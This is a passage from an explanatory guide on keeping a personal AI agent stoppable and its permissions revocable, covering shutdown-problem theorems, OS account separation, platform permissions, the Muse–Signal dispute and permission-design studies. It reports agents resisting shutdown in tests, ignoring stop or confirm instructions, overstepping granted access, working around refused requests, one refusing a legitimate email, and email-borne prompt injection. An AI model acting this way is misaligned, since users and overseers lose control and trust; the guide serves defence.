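By the first theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get it pressed. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that Ruth will press the button, and the agent can reduce this to 0.1. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5 and interfering has an expected value of 9. The theorem holds even without numbers like these, as long as the agent has consistent preferences, can think one step ahead, prefers better chances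 of better outcomes, and judges interference only by its results.

An agent with no preference between running and shutting down would escape this theorem, but the second theorem shows that such cases are rare. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be useful, it must prefer finding five facts to finding four in the same amount of time. Six short runs, in which it finds from zero to five facts, and six long runs with the same results make 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent considers a short run with three facts exactly equal to a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. It can therefore lack a preference in at most six pairs, and in the other 30 it will have a reason to influence the button. The proof assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly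 equal.

According to the third theorem, more patient agents will sacrifice more to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 later. If a shutdown is coming after the first step, the agent can use that step to find 50 facts, or to prevent the shutdown and find 101 facts afterwards. Given its preferences, it should prevent the shutdown. A less patient agent would sacrifice less, but an impatient agent is of little use for long tasks.

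Thornley thinks training the agent to dislike interfering with the button can be only part of the solution. Training can cover particular kinds of interference, but nobody can yet check whether the agent has learned a general aversion or only an aversion to those examples, or whether the aversion is strong enough to withstand an unusually tempting opportunity.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. A request can similarly change an agent's preferences. The request is evidence that carrying on will turn out badly, and an agent that cares about human wishes will no longer be indifferent between obeying it and interfering with the shutdown button. Thorstad argues that special training against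 interference is necessary only if the agent is already inclined to ignore such requests.

Thorstad's paper is about preventing catastrophes that would threaten humanity, where an urgent human request would give the agent a lot of information. Ruth's request to stop sorting a folder gives it much less, and the agent may not be sure that the message came from her. Thorstad's reply therefore works on a personal device only if the agent treats a request to stop as good evidence of what its user wants, which is much the same condition as in the off-switch game. According to Thorstad, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, though the tests were limited and clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the behaviour.

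Thornley proposes giving up completeness. In later work with Carissa Cullen and others, which Thorstad describes, the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It tries to do as well as possible in whatever time it has, but it doesn't prefer five minutes to two. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to choose randomly between the available run lengths and to collect as many coins as they could within each. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

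Thorstad objects that this makes the agents perform worse. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one trained to be neutral about the game's length presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could collect. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins an agent can expect to collect. The loss in performance could matter a lot for a personal agent, since Ruth wants hers to keep working when a job needs longer, unless she has told it to stop.

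### Willingness and ability

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) judges that engineers have made real progress on the problem of systems that resist interruption but have "stopped short of a robust solution". Even a complete solution would leave Ruth with a separate problem, because all of these models assume that the switch works. In the off-switch game, the result is 0 whenever the human chooses to switch the agent off. In Thornley's model, the agent shuts down immediately once someone presses the button.

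Even an agent's genuine willingness to be stopped gives the user little protection if her refusals usually fail to take effect, as a small change to the off-switch game shows. Take the more confident agent again and suppose that Ruth never makes a mistake, but that her refusal fails to take effect with probability d, perhaps because it doesn't reach a sub-agent in time. Waiting is now worth 9 - 2d, compared with 7 for acting, so the agent prefers to wait as long as d is below 1. If d is 0.9, it will still ask for her decision every time, even though nine out of ten of her refusals will have no effect.

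Thornley points out that MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them from doing so, so its goals don't affect whether it stops.

An agent with administrator rights can remove the stop control or take away Ruth's right to use it, so the assumption that the switch works may not hold. Even an agent that is willing to stop could install an update that accidentally disables the control, and both it and Ruth might fail to notice until she needs it.

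In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi designs an agent that scores deferring to the human and preserving her access to the switch as separate goals, and ranks both above its ordinary task. He claims that this is the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. But the agent still has to pursue these goals correctly, and Carey argued that a stop control shouldn't depend on that.

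An agent's willingness to be stopped still matters, because permissions can't cover everything. For example, they can't prevent an agent from giving Ruth a misleading reason to let it continue. But that willingness depends mostly on the company that trains the model, and Ruth can't verify it. She can check which accounts have administrator rights on her laptop, and whether the agent's account can change the program that is supposed to stop it.

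## Setting up the device so that the user outranks the agent

Ruth's laptop fails both checks. Her agent runs under her own account, which has administrator rights, so it can change any program on the laptop, including any meant to stop it. She can fix most of this in an evening with ordinary operating system features, but she has to do the steps in the right order.

### Five steps, in order

Ruth quits the agent and creates a standard account for it, without administrator rights. She reinstalls the agent under that account and checks that its background service runs there too, because the account's limits don't apply to a service that runs as root. Then she shares the document folder with the new account and keeps the rest of her files private. She does this before changing any passwords, since an agent still running under her account could read the new ones as she saved them.

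Next, she creates an administrator account and removes administrator rights from the account she uses every day. She writes the administrator password on paper instead of saving it in her password manager, which the agent has been able to read. For the same reason, she changes the passwords for her everyday account, her mail and the password manager itself. She gives the agent a separate vault with only the logins it needs.

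Because the agent used to have administrator rights, it may have left behind an extra account or a scheduled job. Ruth should look for both, though only reinstalling the operating system would make certain that nothing remains. Anyone with a new laptop can avoid this problem by creating the accounts before installing an agent.

The third step is to protect the files that contain the agent's permission settings. The harness often keeps them in the home folder of the account it runs under, where the agent can change them and so decide its own permissions. Ruth makes the administrator account the owner of these files and gives the agent's account read-only access. She also has to protect the folder they are in, because on macOS and Linux a program that can write to a folder can usually replace a file there, even if it can't change the file itself. The harness's program files need the same protection,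 since they contain the code that enforces the settings. The agent can then no longer update itself, so Ruth has to install its updates.

Fourth, she moves account recovery out of the agent's reach, since password reset links currently arrive in the mailbox it reads. She sets up a second mailbox that she never connects to the agent. Moving every account to it would be tedious, so she makes it the recovery address only for the few that control the rest: her mail, her password manager and any online account that can reset her laptop password. Her login codes come from an app on her phone or a small hardware key, not from the password manager.

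Finally, Ruth needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent. A message telling it to stop works only if the harness passes the message on and the model follows it. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that NewCore, an AI agent security company, described such a failure in xAI's Grok Bot. One owner told the bot four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried to access every app it had ever been connected to. NewCore counted 31 attempts by two bots in five days, none of which reached any data, and said xAI had confirmed there was no off switch for this behaviour. NewCore has a commercial interest in such findings, but xAI added a switch soon afterwards.

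Ruth can stop the agent herself from the administrator account. She can end every process running under the agent's account, then disable that account so that nothing starts under it again. She should try this while the agent is doing a harmless task, before she needs it.

The table shows how these steps change the access control matrix. As before, "edit" is the power to add or remove any right in an account's row.

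| | Document folder | Ruth's other files | Ruth's password vault | Agent's permission settings | All accounts' rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: Ruth and the agent** | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | edit |
| **After: administrator** | none | none | none | read, write | edit |
| **After: Ruth's everyday account** | read, write | read, write | read, write | none | none |
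| **After: agent** | read, write | none | none | read | none |

The agent keeps its rights over the document folder, which it needs for the Friday sorting job, and loses nearly all its others. The administrator account now has final authority over the laptop. It starts with no rights over Ruth's files but can give itself some, so she has to keep its password safe from people as well as from the agent. Her mail and calendar aren't in the table because the agent's tokens for them work as they did before.

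### Where to run the agent

Instead of a separate account, Ruth could run her agent in a container or a virtual machine. A container is a set of limits that the operating system places on a program so that it can reach only certain files and network addresses. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, running as a program on the real one.

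| Place | What the agent can reach | Who can end it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own account | Everything the user can open, including saved logins, and the whole system if the account has administrator rights | The user, unless the agent has administrator rights and gets in the way | None |
| Separate standard account | Its own files, folders the user shares, and apps open to all accounts | Any administrator | The user has to share folders and set up logins again |
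| Container | Only the files and network addresses on its list | The user or an administrator, from outside the container | Tasks fail when they need something that isn't on the list |
| Virtual machine | Its own simulated disk, shared folders and usually the network | The user, by closing the virtual machine | It needs a lot of memory, and the agent can't easily operate the user's normal apps |
| Spare computer | That computer, any logins on it and usually the home network | Anyone who can switch it off | The user has to maintain a second machine and copy files to it |
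| Provider's cloud | Connected accounts and uploaded files | The provider, and the user through the provider's controls | The agent can't open local files and apps directly, but it works while the laptop is off |

None of these places limits what the agent's tokens let it do in online accounts. Isolation protects the files and programs on the laptop, but how much it protects them depends on what she shares. For example, a virtual machine with write access to her whole home folder protects very little.

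For Ruth, a separate account is probably the best choice, because it protects her administrator rights and most of her files with little inconvenience. A virtual machine makes more sense for someone whose agent downloads and runs unfamiliar programs, because a harmful program would have to break out of the simulated computer before it could damage the real one. Running the agent in the cloud keeps it off the laptop, but then Ruth can end it only through controls the provider runs.

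### Windows

Windows 11 can create the agent's account itself. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview version in which the agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The agent can click and type there while the user does something else, and Microsoft says the user can watch it and take over. For common tasks, the separate session uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine.

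An agent in the workspace can ask for access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user can always allow this, never allow it, or have Windows ask every time. The setting appears to cover all six folders together, so Ruth would have to open up her photos to let the agent sort her documents. She could avoid this by moving her Documents folder out of her profile and sharing it separately. The agent's account can also use any folder open to everyone who signs in to the computer, and any app available to all users.

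One of Microsoft's principles is that an agent must not have more rights than the user who started it, including administrator rights. As worded, this would let an agent have administrator rights if Ruth's everyday account has them, so the principle protects her only once she has given up those rights in that account.

Microsoft lists a known problem that could make it harder to stop the agent. A user who shuts down the computer while Copilot is active may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC". The warning refers to the agent, but a user who takes it literally might cancel the shutdown.

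Microsoft Execution Containers, which are now generally available, set narrower limits. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, an announcement on the Windows blog, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent can read and write the website's files and read the server's configuration, but can't access anything else. If it tries to change the configuration to finish faster, the container should block the change, because the agent doesn't control the policy. Ruth could similarly let her agent read and write in the document folder, only read her old tax returns, and open nothing else. But Microsoft designed the feature for developers and IT administrators, so she will probably depend on the agent's maker to use it and choose sensible limits.

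Administrator protection, another Windows 11 feature, makes it harder for a program to gain administrator rights unnoticed. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), even an administrator works with ordinary rights most of the time when the feature is on. When a program needs more, Windows asks the user to approve the request through Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. Windows then uses a hidden account to give that program alone administrator rights, and removes them when the program ends.

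The feature works on home editions of Windows 11 but is off by default. It can't undo what a program did while it had administrator rights, such as creating a second administrator account.

### macOS

On a Mac, Ruth would create a standard account for the agent and be careful with two permissions that can weaken the separation between its account and hers. One is Full Disk Access, which can include data from other user accounts, according to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*. File permissions should still keep a program in a standard account out of her private folders, but she would be relying on one layer of protection instead of two.

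The other is System & App Protection Override, the new macOS 27.3 permission to control other apps. Apple warns that an app with this permission can see every window and capture every keystroke unless the user limits it to particular apps. Without that limit, if Ruth typed her administrator password while the agent was recording, the agent would have the password.

Apple now steers users towards giving an app access to chosen folders rather than the whole disk. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the beta version, in which the default button lets the user choose folders. To give an app the whole disk, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. Tsai, a Mac developer, would also like a read-only option, since an agent that only needs to summarise files currently gets the right to delete them too. He still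 hears from customers whose apps are missing from the list of permissions, so Ruth can't be certain that the list is complete.

While an app uses the override to control another, macOS displays a reminder at the top of the screen. Help Net Security reported that early testers found it annoying because they couldn't hide it, though this is arguably an advantage when the app is an agent. Users can, however, turn off the warnings with Terminal commands, according to the German news report *macOS 27.3*, but they lose some of the new controls by doing so. An agent with Terminal access and sufficient rights might be able to do the same.

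macOS 27 also protects the file in which the system records each user's privacy permissions. Its new location stops attackers with Full Disk Access from changing those permissions, according to a post that Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. A commenter added that the file is still writable if the user has turned off System Integrity Protection, which guards important system files even against root. Ruth should leave that protection on, even if the agent suggests turning it off to fix a problem. By default, macOS 27 also refuses an app access to data belonging to other developers' apps, without showing a prompt, as Crosley explains in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. A user who wants to allow it has to do so in the settings.

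In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta When Deployed*, an Apple engineer answered a developer's complaint by saying that macOS 27 removed only the old way of granting Accessibility permission centrally, and that a newer management setting replaces it. Employers may therefore have lost less control than the complaint suggested, and on a work laptop they may still outrank both the user and the agent.

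### Android and iOS

Phones keep apps apart by default, so an agent's reach depends largely on a few system permissions. On Android, notification access lets an app read other apps' notifications, and accessibility access lets it read the screen and operate other apps. A smartwatch app needs notification access to show notifications on the watch, and many blind people rely on accessibility access to have the screen read aloud. But a Russian-language guide, GSMinfo's *ИИ-агент Meta прочитал переписку в Signal, к которой не имел доступа*, calls these the most dangerous permissions to give an agent because they apply to all apps at once. Android lists the apps with notification access under "Special access" in its app settings.

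An agent with notification access on Ruth's phone might also see login codes that arrive by text message, unless Android hides them. An app that generates the codes avoids this, but an agent that can read the screen could still see a code while she has the app open.

iOS gives other companies' agents less access. Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, can read the screen in iOS 27, but users can exclude individual apps in the Siri settings.

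### Muse and private Signal messages

In November 2026, a dispute over Meta's personal agent, Muse, showed what these permissions can do. Muse uses a separate connector for each service, and according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Meta promises users on its privacy page that "You set your permissions per connector". A user who has not connected Signal, an encrypted messaging app, would therefore expect Muse to have no access to her Signal messages.

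Reuters reported that Meta's Muse AI could read Signal messages. A Meta employee said that Muse had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister, although she had never knowingly connected the app. Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, then tested Muse together. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reported that Muse read Signal messages when asked, on Android through notification access and on a Mac through accessibility and screenshot tools, using permissions from its initial setup. The iPhone blocked the same requests. The tests didn't show any break in Signal's encryption, which protects messages between devices but not text already on the screen.

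Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said that Muse could use other apps only through permissions that users had explicitly granted. It also said that employees test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. That makes the employee's experience weaker evidence about the public version. The tests don't rely on her account, but they show only that Muse could read the messages when asked, not how often it does so unprompted.

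Meta and the employee may both be right about consent. Suppose Ruth refuses to connect any of the five messaging apps on her Android phone to an agent, but allows notification access during setup. The agent can still read incoming messages from all five apps, as long as their notifications show the text. The matrix lists notification access as a single "read" in one column, but that column contains copies of what is in the others. Ruth did grant the permission, as Meta would point out, but she also refused to connect the apps whose messages it exposes.

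A similar disagreement had arisen in September over the Mac version. Jason Aten, an Inc. columnist, found that Muse could read his messages even though he thought he had denied it permission, and Meta argued that he must have granted it. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that this case led Apple to promise the new disk controls.

Signal responded on 20 November by blocking screenshots inside the app, by default on iOS 27 and, on Android, when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the protection off. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), calls this remedy "incomplete" because an agent could still retrieve messages from files on the device. Whittaker also says that Signal can't reliably block screenshots on Mac. TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents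 out of your private chats* explains that the Mac's protections against continuous screen recording don't apply to single screenshots.

The new protection also doesn't cover notifications, according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, so it wouldn't have prevented what Reuters found on Android. And it can't protect messages on the other person's phone if that person has turned it off. On the Mac, an Apple update in the same week closed the particular route that Muse had used, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026).

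Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to exclude their apps from AI access, including through files and notifications. This would block more kinds of access than blocking screenshots does, but it could also let the app's developer decide instead of the user. Ruth might be unable to let her own agent read an app if its developer had excluded it. Signal's current protection leaves that choice with the user.

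Ruth can protect her notifications without waiting for such a feature. She can set Signal to leave the sender's name and the text out of them, which hides both from every app with notification access. She can also deny that access to any agent app on her phone. Her own agent doesn't need it, since she sends her instructions through the chat app.

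## Granting permissions that can be taken back

Ruth can refuse notification access because her agent doesn't need it. But the agent can't write the morning briefing without reading some of her mail, so she has to give it permission to do that. How easily she can take that permission back depends on what it covers.

### What a permission has to specify

A complete permission specifies which resource the agent may use, what it may do with that resource, how long the permission lasts and who approves each use. Products often ask the user about only one or two of these. Ruth wanted a daily summary, so she clicked one button to connect her mailbox. That click also gave the agent permission, with no end date, to send messages and access every message she had ever received.

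Part of the reason is OAuth, the standard that many online services use to ask for consent and issue tokens. *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes OAuth as designed mainly for a user who is present and approves a fixed set of permissions in advance. An agent works out which permissions it needs as it works, often while the user is away. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, points out that OAuth permissions are also too broad. They cover a type of operation, such as transferring money, when the user's task may require only one transfer of $100 to Bob.

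How easily a permission can be taken back depends most on how long it lasts and who approves its use. The table compares four ways of deciding these two things, using an example in which the agent tries to forward a bank statement at seven in the morning, while Ruth is asleep.

| Method | Who decides | What happens to the bank statement | What Ruth has to take back later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Ruth, at that moment | It waits until she wakes up | Nothing, because each approval covers one action |
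| Fixed rule | Ruth, in advance | The rule allows or blocks it at once | The rule, which stays until she changes it |
| Expiring permission | Ruth, in advance | It goes out if the permission is still valid | Nothing, once the permission has ended |
| Second model as reviewer | The model, at that moment | It goes out if the model thinks it fits the task | The model's power to approve |

Most products combine several methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Of these, 14 let users write rules, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working, and 16 let users limit what the agent could reach.

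### Asking every time

Having the agent ask every time gives Ruth the most precise control. She sees the actual message and recipient, and her approval ends as soon as the agent has used it. But the harness has to enforce this step, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask. The Meta safety director whose inbox OpenClaw deleted had told it to "confirm before acting", and it went ahead anyway.

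Even an enforced question doesn't help much if the user has stopped reading. People who see many similar requests begin to approve them automatically, which is known as prompt fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this by interviewing 18 people who work in software between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

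Just under half of those 107 said they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

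Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. That doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because a careful user would also approve most requests if most were reasonable. But nobody can tell a considered approval from an automatic one, and an automatic approval is as uninformative here as in the off-switch game.

People do pay attention to some requests. About three-quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two-thirds do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. More than half said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, the first access Ruth gave hers. The respondents were mostly describing programming agents, and they volunteered through professional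 contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

These answers suggest that Ruth should have her agent ask only before actions that are hard to undo. If it reads 40 messages a day and sends three, asking about everything would produce 43 prompts, and asking only about sending would produce three. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether the user can reverse the action, and how.

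Refusing a request can be less effective than it looks. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set. If Ruth refuses to let her agent open a file of passwords, she may mean only that file, or she may want the agent to stop trying to log in altogether. She can't specify which with a single "deny" button, so she needs a rule for the broader refusal.

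### Fixed rules

A fixed rule might allow the agent to read the inbox, require approval before it sends a message and forbid it from deleting any. The rule applies even while Ruth is asleep, and hidden text in an email can't override it. She can read all her rules in one place and change them without remembering what she approved last month.

This is difficult because she has to decide before she knows the circumstances. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people without a software background handle this. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and the others included those the assigned tasks required.

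One group approved or refused every action. A second group left the decisions to a reviewing model. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection. The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group that used rules than in the group that decided every time, and about 15 points lower than with the reviewing model. The margins of error are wide, but both differences are statistically reliable.

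Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the system still prompted them for a decision each time one of those rules applied. The 35 people in this group faced 245 unwanted actions, and 148 of them went through. Participants had personally approved 133 of those, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

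People who answered fewer prompts also made worse decisions, which is surprising because prompt fatigue would suggest the opposite. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Perhaps people who have already written a rule feel they have dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this because the three designs differed in several ways. The agent was also simulated, and people might be more careful with their own money and messages.

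Ruth should use "never" wherever she can. If she can't think of a good reason for the agent to delete mail, a rule that forbids it protects her better than one that requires her approval, because she could approve a deletion by mistake. She can change the rule later if a reason comes up.

Rules also depend on the software correctly identifying what each action does. A rule against deletion has no effect on a tool called "tidy mailbox" if the system hasn't classified it as a tool that deletes messages. Yan built a separate program that used a language model to classify tools from their names and descriptions. On 100 new tools, its main label matched human judgments for 90%, but its full set of labels matched for only 69%. The test deliberately included difficult tools, so it probably understates the method's accuracy in ordinary use. The program asked the user when a classification was uncertain,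 and followed the strictest rule when several applied.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review each action without interrupting Ruth. It can also consider context, which a fixed rule can't. It might allow the agent to send her dentist a new appointment time but block it from sending the dentist her tax return.

In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model did almost as well as people who decided every time. But the model can misunderstand what it reads, and an attacker can write text aimed at the reviewer as well as the agent. Ruth also can't predict the reviewer's decisions from a setting she has chosen.

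Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that users don't always know when a reviewing model is making a permission decision. They tested five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They set up each agent with a new account in a clean environment, granted it a few permissions if it offered any, and gave it tasks that required them. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permissions and tried again.

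The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for email drafts, it sometimes created a draft without asking. The browser log showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. A draft does little harm, but Claude was supposed to ask first under that setting. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could rule it out only by blocking the tool completely.

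Codex handled this more openly. Its reviewing model was off by default and users could turn it off again at any time, though the setting applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed a permission, and it refused an email the user had requested because it looked like a prompt injection. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings and freely opened Gmail in its remote browser.

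ChatGPT's refusal suggests a safer role for a second model, as a reviewer that can block an action or refer it to Ruth but can't approve anything she would otherwise have to approve. Its mistakes would then waste her time instead of giving the agent more access. This is less convenient for Ruth than letting the reviewer approve actions, because it doesn't reduce the number of questions she gets.

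Another approach is to train the reviewer on the user's own decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an assistant should be allowed to share in various situations. They built a model that predicted each person's choices from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. The model was right 85% of the time, but only 67% when it had no earlier decisions from the person.

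At 85% accuracy, an agent that made 20 permission requests a day would get about three wrong decisions. Wu and colleagues could raise the accuracy to 94% by accepting only the predictions their model was most confident about, so someone still has to decide the rest. The method also assumes that earlier decisions reflect what people want. If Ruth approved 50 requests because she was tired, the model would learn to approve the next one. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

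### Permissions that users can't withdraw

Whichever method Ruth chooses, she needs a way to take back permissions she has granted. Researchers have paid little attention to this. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They found 30 candidates by following citations from influential papers, then excluded nine that didn't describe a concrete system of this kind for agents. Of the 21, eight had passed peer review, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source project without a paper.

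Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. If Ruth noticed a problem during an afternoon-long task on one of those two, she would have to end the session to revoke the permission. Two other systems changed their rules automatically in response to the user's decisions but gave the user no way to prevent or reverse the changes.

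Twelve of the reviewed systems tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 used precisely defined rules, and 12 left the checking to ordinary program code or the user instead of a model. None fully combined all three, and none came with a proof that the code enforcing its rules was correct.

Commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions later, but folder permissions in Claude Cowork were an important exception. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke one inside the app. A new session started without the permission, as Cowork's warning indicated. But the old session stayed in the app's history, and anyone who reopened it could still use the folder. The only ways they found to end that access permanently were to uninstall the app or, where available, use the operating system's controls.

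Anthropic may have changed this since, and Ruth can find out with the same test. She gives the agent access to a folder that contains one unimportant file, asks it to read the file, and then withdraws the permission. She repeats the request in both the old session and a new one. If either request succeeds, the permission is still in force, whatever the settings page shows. Because her agent runs under its own account, she can also remove that account's access to the folder, which works regardless of the permissions the app has stored.

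Web agents have this problem too. According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang's 2026 review of 18 web agents found that options for revoking access were often missing or deceptive. The review also found that permissions tended to be too coarse and that the system could grant more access than users had agreed to on the screen. This happened to Ruth when she clicked the button for a daily summary.

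### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission ends even if Ruth forgets about it, so it is especially useful for access that she grants for a single task and is unlikely to think about again. But she has to decide what should end it.

A time limit is the simplest choice, but its length is always a guess. If a user gives the agent an hour with her tax records and it finishes in ten minutes, it keeps access for another 50. If the work takes 70 minutes, it loses access before it is done. A time limit also works only if the agent can't renew the permission itself, so a short-lived token doesn't limit access if the agent can keep replacing it with a stored refresh token.

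Some agents tie permissions to a session. This fits the work better, but a permission that lasts as long as the session never really ends if the user can reopen the session months later, as in Cowork.

The best match is a permission that ends with the part of the work that needed it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built PORTICO, which does this for coding agents. It sits between the model and its tools and checks every request. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may ask for later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary permission.

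When PORTICO grants a request, it gives the agent a handle, a reference that the agent has to present each time it uses the permission. The handle is valid only for a particular file, action and task, and only until the grant ends. In one example, the task is to add a timeout setting to a program, which means changing two files:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, src/api.py, and to a test for it.
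2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids this.
3. It asks for the second file, src/serialization.py. The contract lists this file as one that the agent may request, so PORTICO grants access and creates handles for reading and writing it. The agent hasn't opened the file yet.
4. It uses the handles to read and change the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO ends the grant and removes the handles from the options it shows the agent.
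6. The agent tries to use an old handle. PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file. The agent also tries the packaging notes again, and PORTICO refuses as before.

The agent can request a permission the contract provides for, but it can't add one to the contract. It also can't decide when a permission ends, because PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores any model output claiming that it has finished or needs more time. To regain access to the second file after step 5, the agent would need a new grant based on a fresh event, such as a person's approval or a new part of the task.

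Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed the task and stayed within its scope in all ten of their runs. When the agent then tried to reuse the temporary permission, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, while the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, the agent tried to use an old handle to change something after the grant had ended. PORTICO prevented all six changes, and the other version allowed them.

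The contrast is unsurprising, because a system that never revokes permissions will accept an old one. The more useful result from the ten runs is that revocation worked without making the agent fail at its task. In a larger set of 185 programming runs, however, the agent completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. In 42 combinations of task and model on real software projects, it succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for a new one.

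Starting with narrow permissions works much less well if the agent can never get more. When PORTICO allowed only the initial permissions, the agent completed 21% of the tasks in the larger set, compared with 87% when it could ask for more.

PORTICO's guarantee depends on complete mediation: every action the agent takes must pass through the control that checks it. If the agent can open a file through a command that bypasses PORTICO, it can still open the file that way after the grant ends. PORTICO also depends on an accurate contract describing what each tool does, because errors in the contract lead to incorrect permissions. If several requests can run at once, PORTICO has to check a handle immediately before the action.

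The evidence is also limited to programming. Most of the runs used one fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, in test projects built for the study. Santos-Grueiro checked three more powerful models on only three tasks each, and didn't test browsers or connections to online services. He didn't measure how long contracts take to write. Ruth is unlikely to write one for every task, so the agent's maker would have to supply them.

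The idea still suits her Friday job. The agent could receive write access to the document folder when the job starts and lose it when the scheduler, not the model, records that the job has finished. Between Fridays, the agent could not delete her documents even if a malicious email contained instructions to do so. But anything the agent had already read could remain in the conversation, as it could after a mail token is cancelled.

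### Two ways to grant access to Ruth's mail

Ruth wants a summary every morning and occasional help with replies. She could grant this access badly or well:

| | Bad grant | Good grant |
|---|---|---|
| **Resource** | The whole mailbox, including old mail | Messages received since the last briefing, except password resets and anything from her bank |
| **Action** | Read, send, delete and change settings | Read and write drafts, send with approval, never delete or change settings |
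| **Duration** | Until someone revokes it | Reading ends after 30 days unless Ruth renews it, and each approval to send covers one message |
| **Approver** | The agent, if it thinks Ruth would agree | Ruth, who sees the recipient, full text and attachments on a screen the agent can't operate |
| **How it ends** | Ruth tells the agent to stop using her mail | Ruth disconnects the agent on her mail service's security page |

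The bad grant is more convenient, and on most days Ruth wouldn't notice a difference. But if a stranger persuaded the agent by email to misuse the grant, it could search years of messages for account details, send those details to the stranger and delete the evidence. It could also set up a forwarding rule that kept sending her new mail to someone else after she revoked the agent's access.

With the good grant, the same email could affect only a few recent messages, and the agent couldn't send them anywhere without asking Ruth. She might still approve a bad message in a hurry. The morning job runs without waking her, since reading doesn't need approval and drafts can wait until she has time to look at them.

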